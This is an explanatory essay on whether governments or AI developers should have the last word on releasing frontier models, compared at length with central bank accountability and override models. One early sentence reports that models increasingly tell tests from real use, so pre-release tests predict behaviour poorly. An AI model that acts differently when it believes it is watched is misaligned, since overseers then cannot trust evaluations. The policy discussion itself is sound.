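# Should government rather than developers hold final responsibility for releasing frontier AI models?

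## What does it mean to hold final responsibility for a release?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little human oversight. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and the company that built a model usually decides when other people may use it.

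Governments increasingly claim a say. In the United States, six technology chief executives signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that rests largely on voluntary measures, and according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Democrats will have a new chance to legislate when they take over Congress in 2027. The administration also has a framework for testing models, which it had still not published in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats it as a de facto licensing system. It is hard to tell who makes the final decision on the next big American model, partly because the facts are unclear and partly because people use the word "responsible" for several different things.

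### What a release is, and what comes before it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean training data. In pre-training, they run the data through a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result with examples and rewards. They then combine the model with filters, tools and an interface to make a product. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

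A release makes a model available outside the company that built it. The developer may give access only to selected partners, such as security firms. It may sell access to the public through a website or a programming interface (API). The weights then stay on computers under the developer's control, so it can monitor use, tighten safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Or the developer may publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without monitoring.

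One launch can involve several such decisions. A company might give partners access in March, open the model to paying customers in May and publish the weights a year later, and a different person or body could make the final decision each time. Internal use does not count as a release, though it may matter just as much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they decide to do so.

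Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, compares the risk it finds with criteria it chose beforehand, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and tests again. In practice, companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies apply these thresholds differently. Some don't release a model that crosses one, while others add stronger safeguards. Many companies also leave out any margin for error in the tests. A developer may then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular setting, and somebody senior signs off. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes Anthropic's policy, under which executives approve the decision and outsiders review it in some cases.

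Test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, and models have become better at telling a test from real use. This is a problem for whoever decides on a release, whether a company or a ministry.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a company releases a model, a ministry with the power to stop it does nothing, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The company made the first decision, and the ministry made the final one by letting the release stand. A court may order the company to pay for the damage. Newspapers may blame the minister, the chief executive or the hospital's security staff. None of these four facts determines the others.

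The Oxford definition of "responsible" covers both having a duty and being liable to blame when something goes wrong. *Accountability of central banks* (de Haan, Amtenbrink and Eijffinger, 1999) starts from this definition in studying how unelected central bankers answer to the public. A definition by the legal scholar Lastra, which appears in Positive Money's *Shedding light on a Blind Spot* (2023), adds that the accountable party must explain and justify its decisions, as well as take responsibility for fault or damage.

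Final responsibility for a release means having the last word on the decision and answering for it. It does not determine who pays for any harm. A law could give a government the last word and still require the developer to compensate victims, or it could shield from liability a developer that had obtained permission. Moving the last word from the developer to the government would, however, change who the decision-maker answers to. A developer answers mainly to its owners, its customers and the courts, while a minister answers to parliament and eventually to voters.

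A party can hold power over a model without bearing the consequences of its decisions, or bear the consequences without holding power. Wang calls the first case "authority without consequence", because a model's developer judges danger in general but does not live with the results inside a particular bank or hospital. He proposes giving the organisation that uses the model the final say over each consequential action, while leaving strong authority over the most dangerous capabilities upstream. The same criticism could apply to an official who blocks a useful model and never hears from the people it would have helped.

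The right to inspect a model can also be mistaken for final authority over its release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are separated. Companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can warn but cannot stop anything. The milestones for the September accord fit this description. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have a committee of their own boards review compliance by the end of January 2027. These steps add people who check, but none of the milestones that the White House listed gives anyone outside a company the power to halt a release.

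Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish answerability from accountability. A company that publishes its reasons is answerable, but it becomes accountable only if a bad explanation can lead to consequences such as a correction or a sanction.

### Three features of accountability

Central banks are a useful comparison because governments delegated a technical and consequential decision to them, setting interest rates, and then had to work out how to hold them accountable. The comparison is loose in one respect, since a parliament gives a central bank its task by law, whereas developers decide on releases because they own the models. De Haan and colleagues break accountability into three features: who defines and ranks the objectives, how transparent the decisions are, and who bears final responsibility.

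One question is who sets the objectives. In New Zealand, the governor of the central bank had to agree a tight target range for inflation with the government. The American central bank had several goals that could conflict (employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates), and the law did not rank them. De Haan and colleagues hold that elected politicians should define and rank the objectives, since otherwise nobody has a standard for judging the bank. For a model release, the objective is an acceptable level of risk, ranked against the benefits of wide access or a lead over foreign rivals. AI companies now largely set this level for themselves. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A government could do the same for AI and still leave each release decision to the developer.

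A transparent central bank publishes minutes, regular reports and an account of whether it met its goals. A transparent developer would publish its test results, the threshold it applied, its reasons for releasing the model and any serious warning it overruled. If government can intervene, it owes the public the same openness. The American record in 2026 is poor. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it. Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed description of a model's ability to attack computer networks could help attackers. De Haan and colleagues also accept secrecy for central banks, but want the law to state in advance what the bank may withhold.

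In their account, final responsibility depends on whether parliament can monitor the central bank and change its law, whether the government can override the bank, and whether the governor can lose the job over poor results. The first two conditions carry over to AI easily enough, but the third does not, because a minister cannot dismiss the chief executive of a private company. The nearest equivalent may be the loss of a licence.

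A government overrides a decision when it replaces one made by the body that normally decides, and its power to do this can be stronger or weaker. The strongest form is a right to issue instructions, which the Dutch finance minister had over the central bank under a 1948 law. A weaker form is a right to approve, suspend, annul or defer a decision. The German government, for example, could suspend decisions of the Bundesbank's council but could not replace them with its own policy. The weakest form is a right to strike down decisions on legal grounds alone. In the case of AI, a government that can only suspend or block releases can make release policy stricter than the developer wants, but not looser. A government with a right to instruct could also order a release that the developer thinks unwise.

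The power to override a decision also creates responsibility when it goes unused. De Haan and colleagues interpret the Dutch minister's choice not to override the bank as approval of its policy, for which parliament could hold him accountable. By the same logic, a government that gains the power to stop a model's release shares responsibility for every release it allows. De Haan and colleagues add that the law should specify when an override is allowed, make each use public and provide for review, so that politicians do not use it to exert improper influence.

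The three features can vary separately, and only final responsibility takes the decision away from the body that makes it. De Haan and colleagues scored the laws of 16 central banks and compared accountability with independence. Final responsibility had a strong negative relationship with independence, transparency had a weak negative one, and objectives had no significant relationship. The strong result is partly due to overlap between the measures, because their index of independence also counts where final responsibility lies. Still, a bank can plausibly explain its decisions more fully without giving up any power, and so can a developer.

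### From the developer alone to state ownership

Final responsibility is a matter of degree. *A Theory of Central Bank Accountability*, a discussion paper by Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling, treats government as holding more of it the easier it is to override the central bank. For a release, this depends on the political, legal and practical obstacles a government faces in replacing the developer's decision. The developer has the last word if those obstacles are prohibitive, whatever formal powers the government has, but its decision is really a proposal if there are almost none.

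Even if a developer alone decides whether to release a model, the legislature could pass a law against that particular model, but it would have to fight a full political battle to do so, probably after the release.

Under a government override, the developer decides and the release goes ahead unless the government acts. How much this changes depends almost entirely on how hard it is for the government to act. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and the bill would bar every other agency from suspending a model, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.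 A much easier override had already happened in June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to order Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can impose such sanctions without a specific statute, fixed rules or much justification. Both are government overrides, but under the bill the executive would need a judge's agreement to block a model, whereas with export controls it could act alone.

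Under an approval regime, developers may not release a model until a public authority permits it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as templates, and considers requiring approval for training, the release of weights and access through an API. A refusal need not be final. In the version that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out, regulators who found the tests unconvincing could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model.

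Under state ownership, there is no private developer for the government to overrule. The closest proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is a partnership between companies and a group of allied governments under American leadership. But ownership alone does not determine who makes the final decision. Most central banks are public bodies, yet governments find it hard to overrule them because the law protects their decisions. A state laboratory with similar legal protection could be harder to overrule than a private company that depends on government contracts.

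| Arrangement | If government says nothing | Cost of overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The release goes ahead | Very high: a new law |
| Developer with a government override | The release goes ahead | Anything from a court case to an informal order |
| Approval regime | No release | Low: the authority withholds permission |
| State ownership | The managers' decision stands | Low, unless the law protects the managers |

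The middle column matters as much as the last. If an agency has too few staff to examine models, developers can still release them under an override but not under an approval regime. The difference shrinks if the law sets a deadline. If permission follows automatically after, say, 60 days without a decision, an approval regime is in effect an override with a waiting period.

How a system works in practice can also differ from its formal category. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The testing framework that followed was nominally voluntary. The Cato Institute commentary notes that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would likely use export controls again on a company that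 does not "cooperate". A company that believes him will ask the government for permission even if no law requires it.

Overriding a developer's decision to release a model also becomes harder with time. While the model runs only on the developer's computers, a government can still order its withdrawal after release, though this disrupts the people who have come to rely on it. Once the weights are public, they cannot be recalled, so a government has an effective final say over an open-weight model only if it decides before the release.

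Some developers accept in principle that government should be able to block a model. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that Anthropic told the governor in October 2026 that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds a serious risk. People still disagree about how far such a power should reach and what drawbacks using it would have. Internal use, access for partners, public access through an API and publication of the weights are different decisions, and the case for giving government final responsibility may be strong for one and weak for another. It may also depend on how severe the harm must be, whose evidence counts, who can appeal and what happens if the government does not respond. Which of these decisions should government make instead of the developer, and under what conditions?

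## What does the central bank model say about moving final responsibility to government?

Economists have studied a narrower version of this question, which is how easily an elected government should be able to overrule the central bank on inflation. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (2002), in *Central Bank Accountability and Transparency*, conclude that an easier override raises the inflation people expect but improves the response to unforeseen events. Whether an easier override is worthwhile depends on the size of the two effects, and their model is simple enough that both can be calculated. It builds on earlier work about why governments struggle to keep a promise of low inflation, and about what they gain and lose by giving control of monetary policy to someone stricter about inflation.

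### Why a well-meaning government inflates too much

Suppose unions and firms agree next year's wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. A government that thinks unemployment is too high therefore has a reason to promise low inflation before wages are agreed and allow more afterwards. The unions understand this and build the higher rate into wages, so inflation rises but firms don't hire more people.

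Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem can arise wherever people act on what they expect a policymaker to do later. Economists call it time inconsistency, which means that the policy that is best to announce in advance is no longer the one the policymaker prefers when the time comes to act. One of their examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. If the government could commit to never building dams there, people would stay away. But people know that once houses stand on the plain, the government will want to build dams to protect them, so they build. Likewise, a government that looked only at existing inventions would refuse to protect them with patents, and would get fewer inventions in future. This can happen even if nobody is ignorant, short-sighted or selfish. Each decision is the best one at the time, but nothing makes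 the policymaker consider how people's expectations of that decision affect what they do beforehand.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, compared the results of keeping a promise of low inflation, breaking it and never making one. Suppose inflation does harm equal to half its square, and each point of unexpected inflation brings a benefit of one. A government that decides afresh each year then chooses an inflation rate of 1. People expect this, so it brings no benefit, and the net harm is 0.5. A government bound to zero inflation does no harm. The best outcome would be to promise zero, win people's trust and then inflate anyway, for a net gain of 0.5, but people who understand the government's motives won't believe the promise.

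Barro and Gordon also found that concern for reputation can partly replace a binding rule. If the public distrusts the government for one year after a broken promise, a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 0.5 now and loses 0.5 a year later. Because the later loss counts for a little less, a promise of zero inflation isn't quite credible, but a promise of low inflation can be. For a government that weighs next year's losses at 90% of this year's, the lowest credible promise is about 0.05, compared with the 1 it would choose without a reputation to lose.

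Good intentions do not solve the problem and can make it worse. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), policymakers who care a lot about unemployment and little about inflation end up with more inflation than policymakers who are stricter about it, and no less unemployment.

### A stricter banker, and a way to overrule him

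A binding rule would remove the temptation, but a rule simple enough to put into law can't provide for every oil crisis. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) considered appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, whom economists call conservative. People expect less inflation from a conservative banker, so wage settlements come down. But such a banker responds poorly to supply shocks, which are unforeseen changes in what the economy can produce. Stabilising the economy after a shock means letting inflation move so that output moves less, and a conservative banker does too little of this. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker places a large but finite weight on inflation, because one who cared about nothing else would let output take the full force of every shock.

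In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) models a government that appoints a conservative banker but can dismiss him if it accepts some loss. In an ordinary year, dismissal isn't worth the loss, so the banker does as he likes. In an extreme shock it would be, and because the banker knows this, he gives the government more of what it wants. The loss has to be large enough to give the banker some independence, since otherwise people would expect high inflation again, but small enough that the government can still correct him in a crisis.

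### The bank decides under the threat of an override

Eijffinger and Hoeberichts used Lohmann's costly override to study what happens when final responsibility moves. The model had already appeared in *A Theory of Central Bank Accountability*, the discussion paper that ties final responsibility to the cost of overriding, and in Hoeberichts's doctoral thesis, *The Design of Monetary Institutions* (1998).

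Events happen in a fixed order. People form their expectations of inflation, a shock hits, and the central bank proposes an inflation rate. The government then either accepts the proposal or pays a fixed cost, c, and sets the rate it prefers. Output follows from this equation:

y = π − πᵉ + v

Here y is output, where zero is its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation and v is the shock, which is negative when it is bad. Output rises above normal only if inflation is higher than people expected or the shock is favourable.

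The government dislikes inflation, and it dislikes output that misses a target, y*, which lies above the normal level. Its loss is

½π² + ½(y − y*)², plus c if it overrides the bank.

The target above normal output is the source of the time inconsistency, since the government can reach it only by surprising people. The bank has the same target but cares more about inflation. Its loss is

½(1 + f − x)π² + ½(y − y*)².

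The number f is the bank's extra weight on inflation, and x is a random element in its preferences that only the bank knows, which matters later for transparency. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts assume that x is smaller than f, so the bank is always stricter than the government.

The inflation rate that would bring output to its target is R = y* + πᵉ − v. A rate closer to R reduces the output shortfall but means more inflation. The government cares equally about inflation and the shortfall, so it chooses R/2. The bank chooses a lower rate, R/(2 + f − x), which is R/3 if f is 1 and x is 0.

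The government's loss grows with the square of the distance between actual inflation and its preferred rate. If it overrides the bank, it therefore gains the square of the gap between the two preferred rates, and it does so only if this gain exceeds the cost. In symbols, it overrides if

c < (f − x)²R² / 4(2 + f − x)².

The bank can anticipate this, so if its preferred rate would provoke an override, it proposes a rate closer to the government's, exactly √c away. The government is then indifferent between accepting and overriding, and Eijffinger and Hoeberichts assume that it accepts. The bank prefers this compromise to an override, which would move inflation to the government's rate.

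### One decision worked through

In an example with arbitrary units, expected inflation is 0.6, the output target is 1, a bad shock is −0.4, and the bank's extra weight on inflation is 1. Output would reach its target at an inflation rate of 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2, so the government wants inflation of 1.0 and the bank wants 0.67. By overriding the bank, the government would gain the square of the 0.33 gap between them, or 0.11.

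If the penalty for overriding the bank is 0.2, overriding isn't worthwhile and the bank keeps its rate of 0.67. If the penalty is 0.04, the bank has to raise its rate, but only to 0.8, which is 1 minus the square root of 0.04.

| Inflation rate | Output | Government's loss before any cost of overriding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67, the bank's choice | −0.33 | 1.11 |
| 0.80, the bank's concession at a cost of 0.04 | −0.20 | 1.04 |
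| 1.00, the government's choice | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The bank concedes only enough to keep the government from overriding it. After that concession, an override would cut the government's loss from 1.04 to 1.00, but the override itself would add 0.04, so the government would gain nothing.

In this model the government threatens to override the bank but never does. The bank keeps its own rate when overriding costs 0.2 and gives way when it costs 0.04, with no override in either case. The absence of overrides therefore doesn't show that the government has no influence. Real governments do sometimes overrule independent bodies, perhaps because those bodies misjudge how far they can go. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts exclude such mistakes by assuming that the bank always knows exactly where the limit is.

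In this example, the threat of an override matters more often when overriding costs less. The bank can keep its own rate as long as R is no further from zero than six times the square root of that cost. When overriding costs 0.2, the limit is about 2.7, and only a shock worse than −1.08 makes the bank give way. When overriding costs 0.04, the limit is 1.2. R is 1.6 even without a shock, so the bank gives way in an ordinary year. Because an override at this lower cost affects ordinary years as well as emergencies, it changes what people expect on average.

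### What a cheaper override does to expectations

The comparison of the two costs held expected inflation at 0.6. That is right for a single decision, because wages are already set when the bank acts. But over time, people learn how the system works and adjust their expectations.

If the government can override the bank without penalty, it in effect sets inflation. In an average year it chooses half of 1 + πᵉ, where πᵉ is expected inflation, so people's expectations are correct only if πᵉ is 1. If the penalty is too high for the government ever to override, the bank chooses a third of 1 + πᵉ, and expected inflation settles at 0.5. Government control doubles expected inflation but doesn't raise average output, which stays at its normal level in both cases because people anticipate the inflation.

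In return, the government responds more strongly to shocks. It raises inflation by half the size of a bad shock, while the bank raises it by a third. After a shock of −0.4, output falls by 0.2 under the government and by 0.27 under the bank.

This seems a poor exchange. The government's own loss function gives an average loss of 1 plus 1/4 of the variance of the shocks if the government decides, and 0.625 plus 5/18 of the variance if the bank does. These fractions are nearly equal, so the government does better only if the typical shock (one standard deviation) is more than about 3.7 times the output target. The figure depends on the bank's extra weight of 1, and a stricter bank would respond less to shocks. But it suggests that full government control is worth having only if the gain from better stabilisation is large or the temptation to inflate is small.

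Between the extremes, expected inflation depends on the cost of overriding. If shocks are small enough to ignore, expected inflation is 0.5 at any cost above 0.0625. It rises as the cost falls below that, reaching 0.6 at a cost of 0.04 and 0.8 at a cost of 0.01. An override with a moderate cost may therefore do little harm in normal times and still be available in a crisis, which is the case Lohmann had in mind.

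### Transparency has the opposite effect

Eijffinger and Hoeberichts treat transparency as a separate route to accountability. Their bank becomes more transparent when the government and the public know more about how much it cares about inflation, for instance from its published minutes. In the model, this means a narrower range for x, the hidden part of its preferences. They state six propositions, three about transparency and three about a cheaper override:

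| Effect on | A more transparent bank | A cheaper override |
|---|---|---|
| The range of shocks over which the bank keeps its own rate | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Expected inflation | Falls | Rises |
| Stabilisation of shocks | Weaker | Stronger |

Both changes leave the bank fewer situations in which it can ignore the government, but they have opposite effects on inflation and stabilisation. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts argue that transparency doesn't really weaken the bank, because it moves the results towards what the bank wants.

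Transparency has an effect because a bank that is laxer than expected adds more inflation than an equally unexpected strict one takes away. Suppose people know only that the bank's extra weight on inflation lies somewhere between 0 and 2. The bank goes half of the way to R if the weight is 0, a third if it is 1, and a quarter if it is 2. Averaged over the whole range, it goes 0.347 of the way, slightly more than the third it would go if everyone knew the weight to be 1. Secrecy therefore makes a bank with a weight of 1 look slightly laxer than it is, and transparency removes that difference.

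In this example, openness makes only a small difference. When the government cannot override the central bank, complete openness lowers expected inflation from about 0.53 to 0.50, whereas handing the decision to the government raises it from 0.50 to 1. A government that made overriding very easy therefore could not expect published minutes to offset the increase.

Eijffinger and Hoeberichts recommend transparency for countries whose credibility problem is serious relative to their need for flexibility. A serious credibility problem means that the government is strongly tempted to inflate (a high y*). They recommend moving final responsibility towards the government where shocks are large and the temptation is comparatively weak. The propositions imply the direction of this advice, but not how large the shocks must be.

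### Does the proof hold?

In the model, making the bank easier to override raises expected inflation. When the bank is already giving way, an easier override moves inflation closer to the government's preferred rate, which is always further from zero than the bank's. After most shocks, this means more inflation. But after a favourable shock so large that output would exceed its target even without inflation, the government wants prices to fall, so an easier override means more deflation. The two effects are equally large for shocks equally far from the point where inflation turns to deflation, but shocks on the inflationary side are more likely, so inflation rises on average. With expected inflation of 0.6, an output target of 1 and shocks with a standard deviation of 1, only about 5% of shocks fall on the deflationary side.

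This reasoning has a gap because it compares inflation at two costs without letting people revise their expectations. If they see more inflation, they expect more, and both the bank and the government then want higher inflation than before. When the bank's extra weight is 1, each extra point of expected inflation adds between a third and a half of a point to actual inflation, so the increases shrink at every step instead of growing without limit. They add up to between 1.5 and 2 times the original increase. The conclusion still holds, and the final effect is larger than the short proof suggests.

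This result depends on several assumptions, and changing some of them would reverse it. The most important is that the government aims for output above the normal level. If y* were zero, the government would have no reason to surprise anyone, expected inflation would be zero whatever the cost of an override, and government control would be better than the bank's because it stabilises more. Orphanides (1999), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, studied a model without a built-in conflict between stable prices and full employment, and found that when discretion makes policy more flexible, a rule is still the best choice only under certain circumstances.

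The result also requires the bank to be stricter than the government. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts assume this because a bank that responded too much to shocks would complicate the analysis, but the assumption determines the sign of the result. If the bank cared less about inflation than the government did, the threat of an override would lower inflation, and people would expect less inflation as overriding became easier. The assumption makes sense for central banks, which governments set up to be strict, but anyone applying the result to AI developers would need to check it separately.

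The claim that inflationary cases are more likely can fail unless shocks are symmetric and small ones are more common than large ones. For example, if the bank were so hard to override that only extreme shocks made it give way, and all the extreme shocks were favourable, making it easier to override would reduce expected inflation.

The model's political assumptions are just as demanding. It assumes that the government shares society's preferences and so never inflates to win an election. If a government did, making overrides easier would do more harm than the model implies. The model also assumes that the government can set any inflation rate it likes after an override, which corresponds to the old Dutch right to issue instructions. A government that could only suspend the bank's decision, as in Germany, might be unable to get the rate it wants. Finally, the model assumes that overriding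 the bank is equally hard for every shock, but in practice it may be easier in an obvious emergency than in a quiet year. If so, the government could act in a crisis with less effect on expected inflation in normal times.

Finally, the model assumes that the parties interact only once. Over many years, a government that could easily override the central bank might hold back to protect its reputation, as in Barro and Gordon's model. Expected inflation could then stay well below 1 even if the government had the last word, although an impatient government would find it harder to hold back.

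### Setting the goal instead of overruling the decision

A government might also avoid much of the trade-off by changing what it asks the bank to do. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1997) proposes giving the bank an inflation target below the rate society wants, low enough to cancel the temptation. In the worked example, the government could appoint a banker who weighs inflation and output exactly as it does, but tell him to aim for an inflation rate of −1. Expected inflation would be zero, and the bank would still offset half of every shock. That is better than either extreme, and the government doesn't need to overrule the bank. The result requires that a rise in unemployment doesn't persist into later years, and to set the target correctly, the government must know how strong the temptation is.

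Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, point out that a fixed target may not cancel the temptation to inflate if wage-setters learn something about a shock before they sign their wage contracts, because the temptation then changes from year to year. They find that a conservative banker is still worth having in that case, even if the government can also give the banker targets and contracts.

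Hoeberichts reaches a similar conclusion for a government that is unsure of the banker's preferences. The best arrangement in his thesis combines a conservative banker with a contract that penalises him for each point of inflation. The government sets the penalty in advance and leaves each decision to the bank. It doesn't need to know how uncertain the banker's preferences are to set the penalty.

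## Has the predicted trade-off appeared in central banking?

The model predicts that a country whose central bank is hard to overrule will have lower and steadier inflation than a country where politicians control monetary policy. Its average output should be about the same, but output should swing more when shocks hit. In the worked example, government control doubled expected inflation, while central bank control made the typical swing in output a third larger.

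Economists cannot directly observe what a government would lose by overriding its central bank, so they have scored central bank laws for independence and compared the scores with inflation and output. Besides the power to override, these scores usually cover other matters, such as who appoints the governor and for how long, so the studies test the model only roughly.

### Lower inflation, at least in rich countries

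*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. The data ran from 1955 to 1988, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*. An earlier study by Bade and Parkin found much the same in 12 developed countries between 1972 and 1986. Briault, Haldane and King, who were Bank of England economists and so had some interest in the answer, reviewed this literature in 1996 (*Independence and Accountability*). They thought the link between independence and low inflation was about as well established as anything in the field. The freedom to set interest rates seemed to matter most, while procedures for appointing governors were of little use in predicting inflation.

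The link looks weaker in a larger group of countries. *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (Campillo and Miron, 1997) compared average inflation in 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. In the 18 richest, going from 0 to 1 on a scale of central bank independence went with about 7 percentage points less inflation a year. Actual laws differ much less than that, and a typical difference (one standard deviation, or 0.16) went with roughly 1.2 points less, when average inflation was about 7%. In the other 44 countries, more independence went with higher inflation, though chance could explain the pattern.

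Campillo and Miron then controlled for other possible causes of inflation, including past inflation, political instability, government debt and how much a country imports. The estimate for the rich countries fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that institutional arrangements play almost no role once other factors are held constant. The data are too limited to establish that, because the regression estimates ten numbers from 18 countries and its margin of error includes the original 7 points.

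In the 31 poorer countries with full data, more independence went with significantly higher inflation, under the same controls. Independence is unlikely to have caused this. One possibility is that high inflation leads countries to make their central banks more independent. *The Evolution of Central Bank Governance around the World* (Crowe and Meade, 2007) documented a steady move towards independence over the previous 10 to 15 years, and a companion paper found that the increases tended to come in more democratic countries and in countries with high past inflation. Another possibility is that politicians interfere with central banks that are independent by law. Briault and colleagues cite work by Cukierman on developing countries, which found no significant link between legal independence and inflation but did find one between inflation and the turnover of governors, a sign of how independent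 they are in practice.

Even in rich countries, the correlation may not show that independence lowers inflation. According to Campillo and Miron, Posen argues that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation, and that where they are politically strong they secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. In his data, independence no longer predicted inflation once he accounted for this opposition. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports a similar criticism, that researchers have found only the immediate cause of low inflation. It also objects that some of the data mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates. Alesina and Summers's data have this problem, because they include years under the Bretton Woods system of fixed rates, which ended in the early 1970s. A central bank that must hold its currency at a fixed rate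 has little freedom to choose its own inflation rate, even if it is legally independent.

A better test is to follow the same countries over time, which removes the effect of any lasting national dislike of inflation. Crowe and Meade did this in *Central Bank Independence and Transparency*. Because inflation may itself cause reform, they also used instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect independence but have no separate effect on inflation. They found that greater independence went with lower inflation. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the instruments affect inflation only through independence, which is difficult to establish for any feature of a country's politics.

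Some indirect evidence also supports the idea of temptation. Economists expect governments to gain less from surprise inflation in countries that trade a lot, partly because it weakens the currency and makes imports more expensive. Campillo and Miron found that such countries do have lower inflation. Across their whole sample, an import share one standard deviation lower was associated with inflation almost 8 points higher. This relationship survived their controls better than the one between central bank independence and inflation. In the model's terms, a government's temptation to inflate may therefore explain more of the difference in inflation between countries than its legal power over the central bank.

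### The missing cost

Studies have mostly not supported the fourth prediction. Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected either the level or the variability of growth and unemployment. The finding on levels fits the model, but the finding on variability doesn't. Briault and colleagues report that most other studies also failed to find this trade-off, and they describe the result as a "free lunch".

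One explanation is that independence does make output less steady, but differences in the shocks countries face hide the effect. An oil exporter and an oil importer may boom and slump at opposite times, and a country dependent on one crop will have a more variable economy than one with many industries. If independence makes output swings a third larger, as in the example, a country whose shocks are a quarter smaller than its neighbour's will have equally steady output despite its stricter bank. Sixteen countries are too few to separate these effects. The doubling of expected inflation should be much easier to see.

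Another explanation is that politicians themselves cause shocks. A government might loosen policy before an election and tighten it afterwards, and an independent bank would avoid both. Briault and colleagues cite Alesina and Gatti for the idea that this benefit could outweigh the bank's weaker response to outside events. If so, the model underestimates the instability governments cause, and making it easier for them to override the bank would add less stability than the model predicts, and perhaps none.

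The countries with independent banks might also have avoided the trade-off. Briault and colleagues suggest that some already had something like an optimal contract, which removes the temptation to inflate without weakening the response to shocks. An override that carries a penalty for the government, like the one Lohmann proposed, could produce a similar pattern, because the bank would give way after the most extreme shocks.

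Making an override easier should still improve the response to shocks if independence weakens that response and noise hides the effect, but it may make things worse if politicians cause many of the shocks. The published comparisons don't show which explanation is right, so the gain from moving final responsibility to government remains theoretical, whereas there is at least some evidence for the rise in inflation.

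### Thirteen questions about the law

A closer test would measure final responsibility separately from the rest of independence. De Haan and colleagues tried this with 13 yes-or-no questions about the laws governing 16 central banks in 1997. Four questions cover the bank's objectives, three its transparency and six its final responsibility. Each yes earns a point, so final responsibility makes up almost half of the total, reflecting the importance de Haan and colleagues attach to it.

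The six questions on final responsibility cover monitoring by parliament, instructions from the government or parliament, review of an override, the bank's right of appeal, changes to the law by a simple majority, and dismissal of the governor for poor performance.

| Central bank | Objectives (of 4) | Transparency (of 3) | Final responsibility (of 6) | Total (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
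| Bank of Canada | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Bank of Japan | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Federal Reserve | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| European Central Bank | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The European Central Bank (ECB) gets its single point on final responsibility because it must report to the European Parliament. No government can instruct it, and changing its law requires every member country to agree. The central banks of Canada, Japan and England each score 4 because their governments can instruct them. But none of the five banks could appeal against an instruction, and none of the five laws made past performance a ground for dismissal.

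A law can score highly even if it makes the central bank hard to override. A right of appeal, for example, earns a point because it makes the procedure fairer, but it also makes it harder for the government to get its way, which in the model would move final responsibility back towards the bank. The index therefore measures how well a law makes someone answerable for monetary policy. This is related to how easily the government can override the bank, but the two can move in opposite directions.

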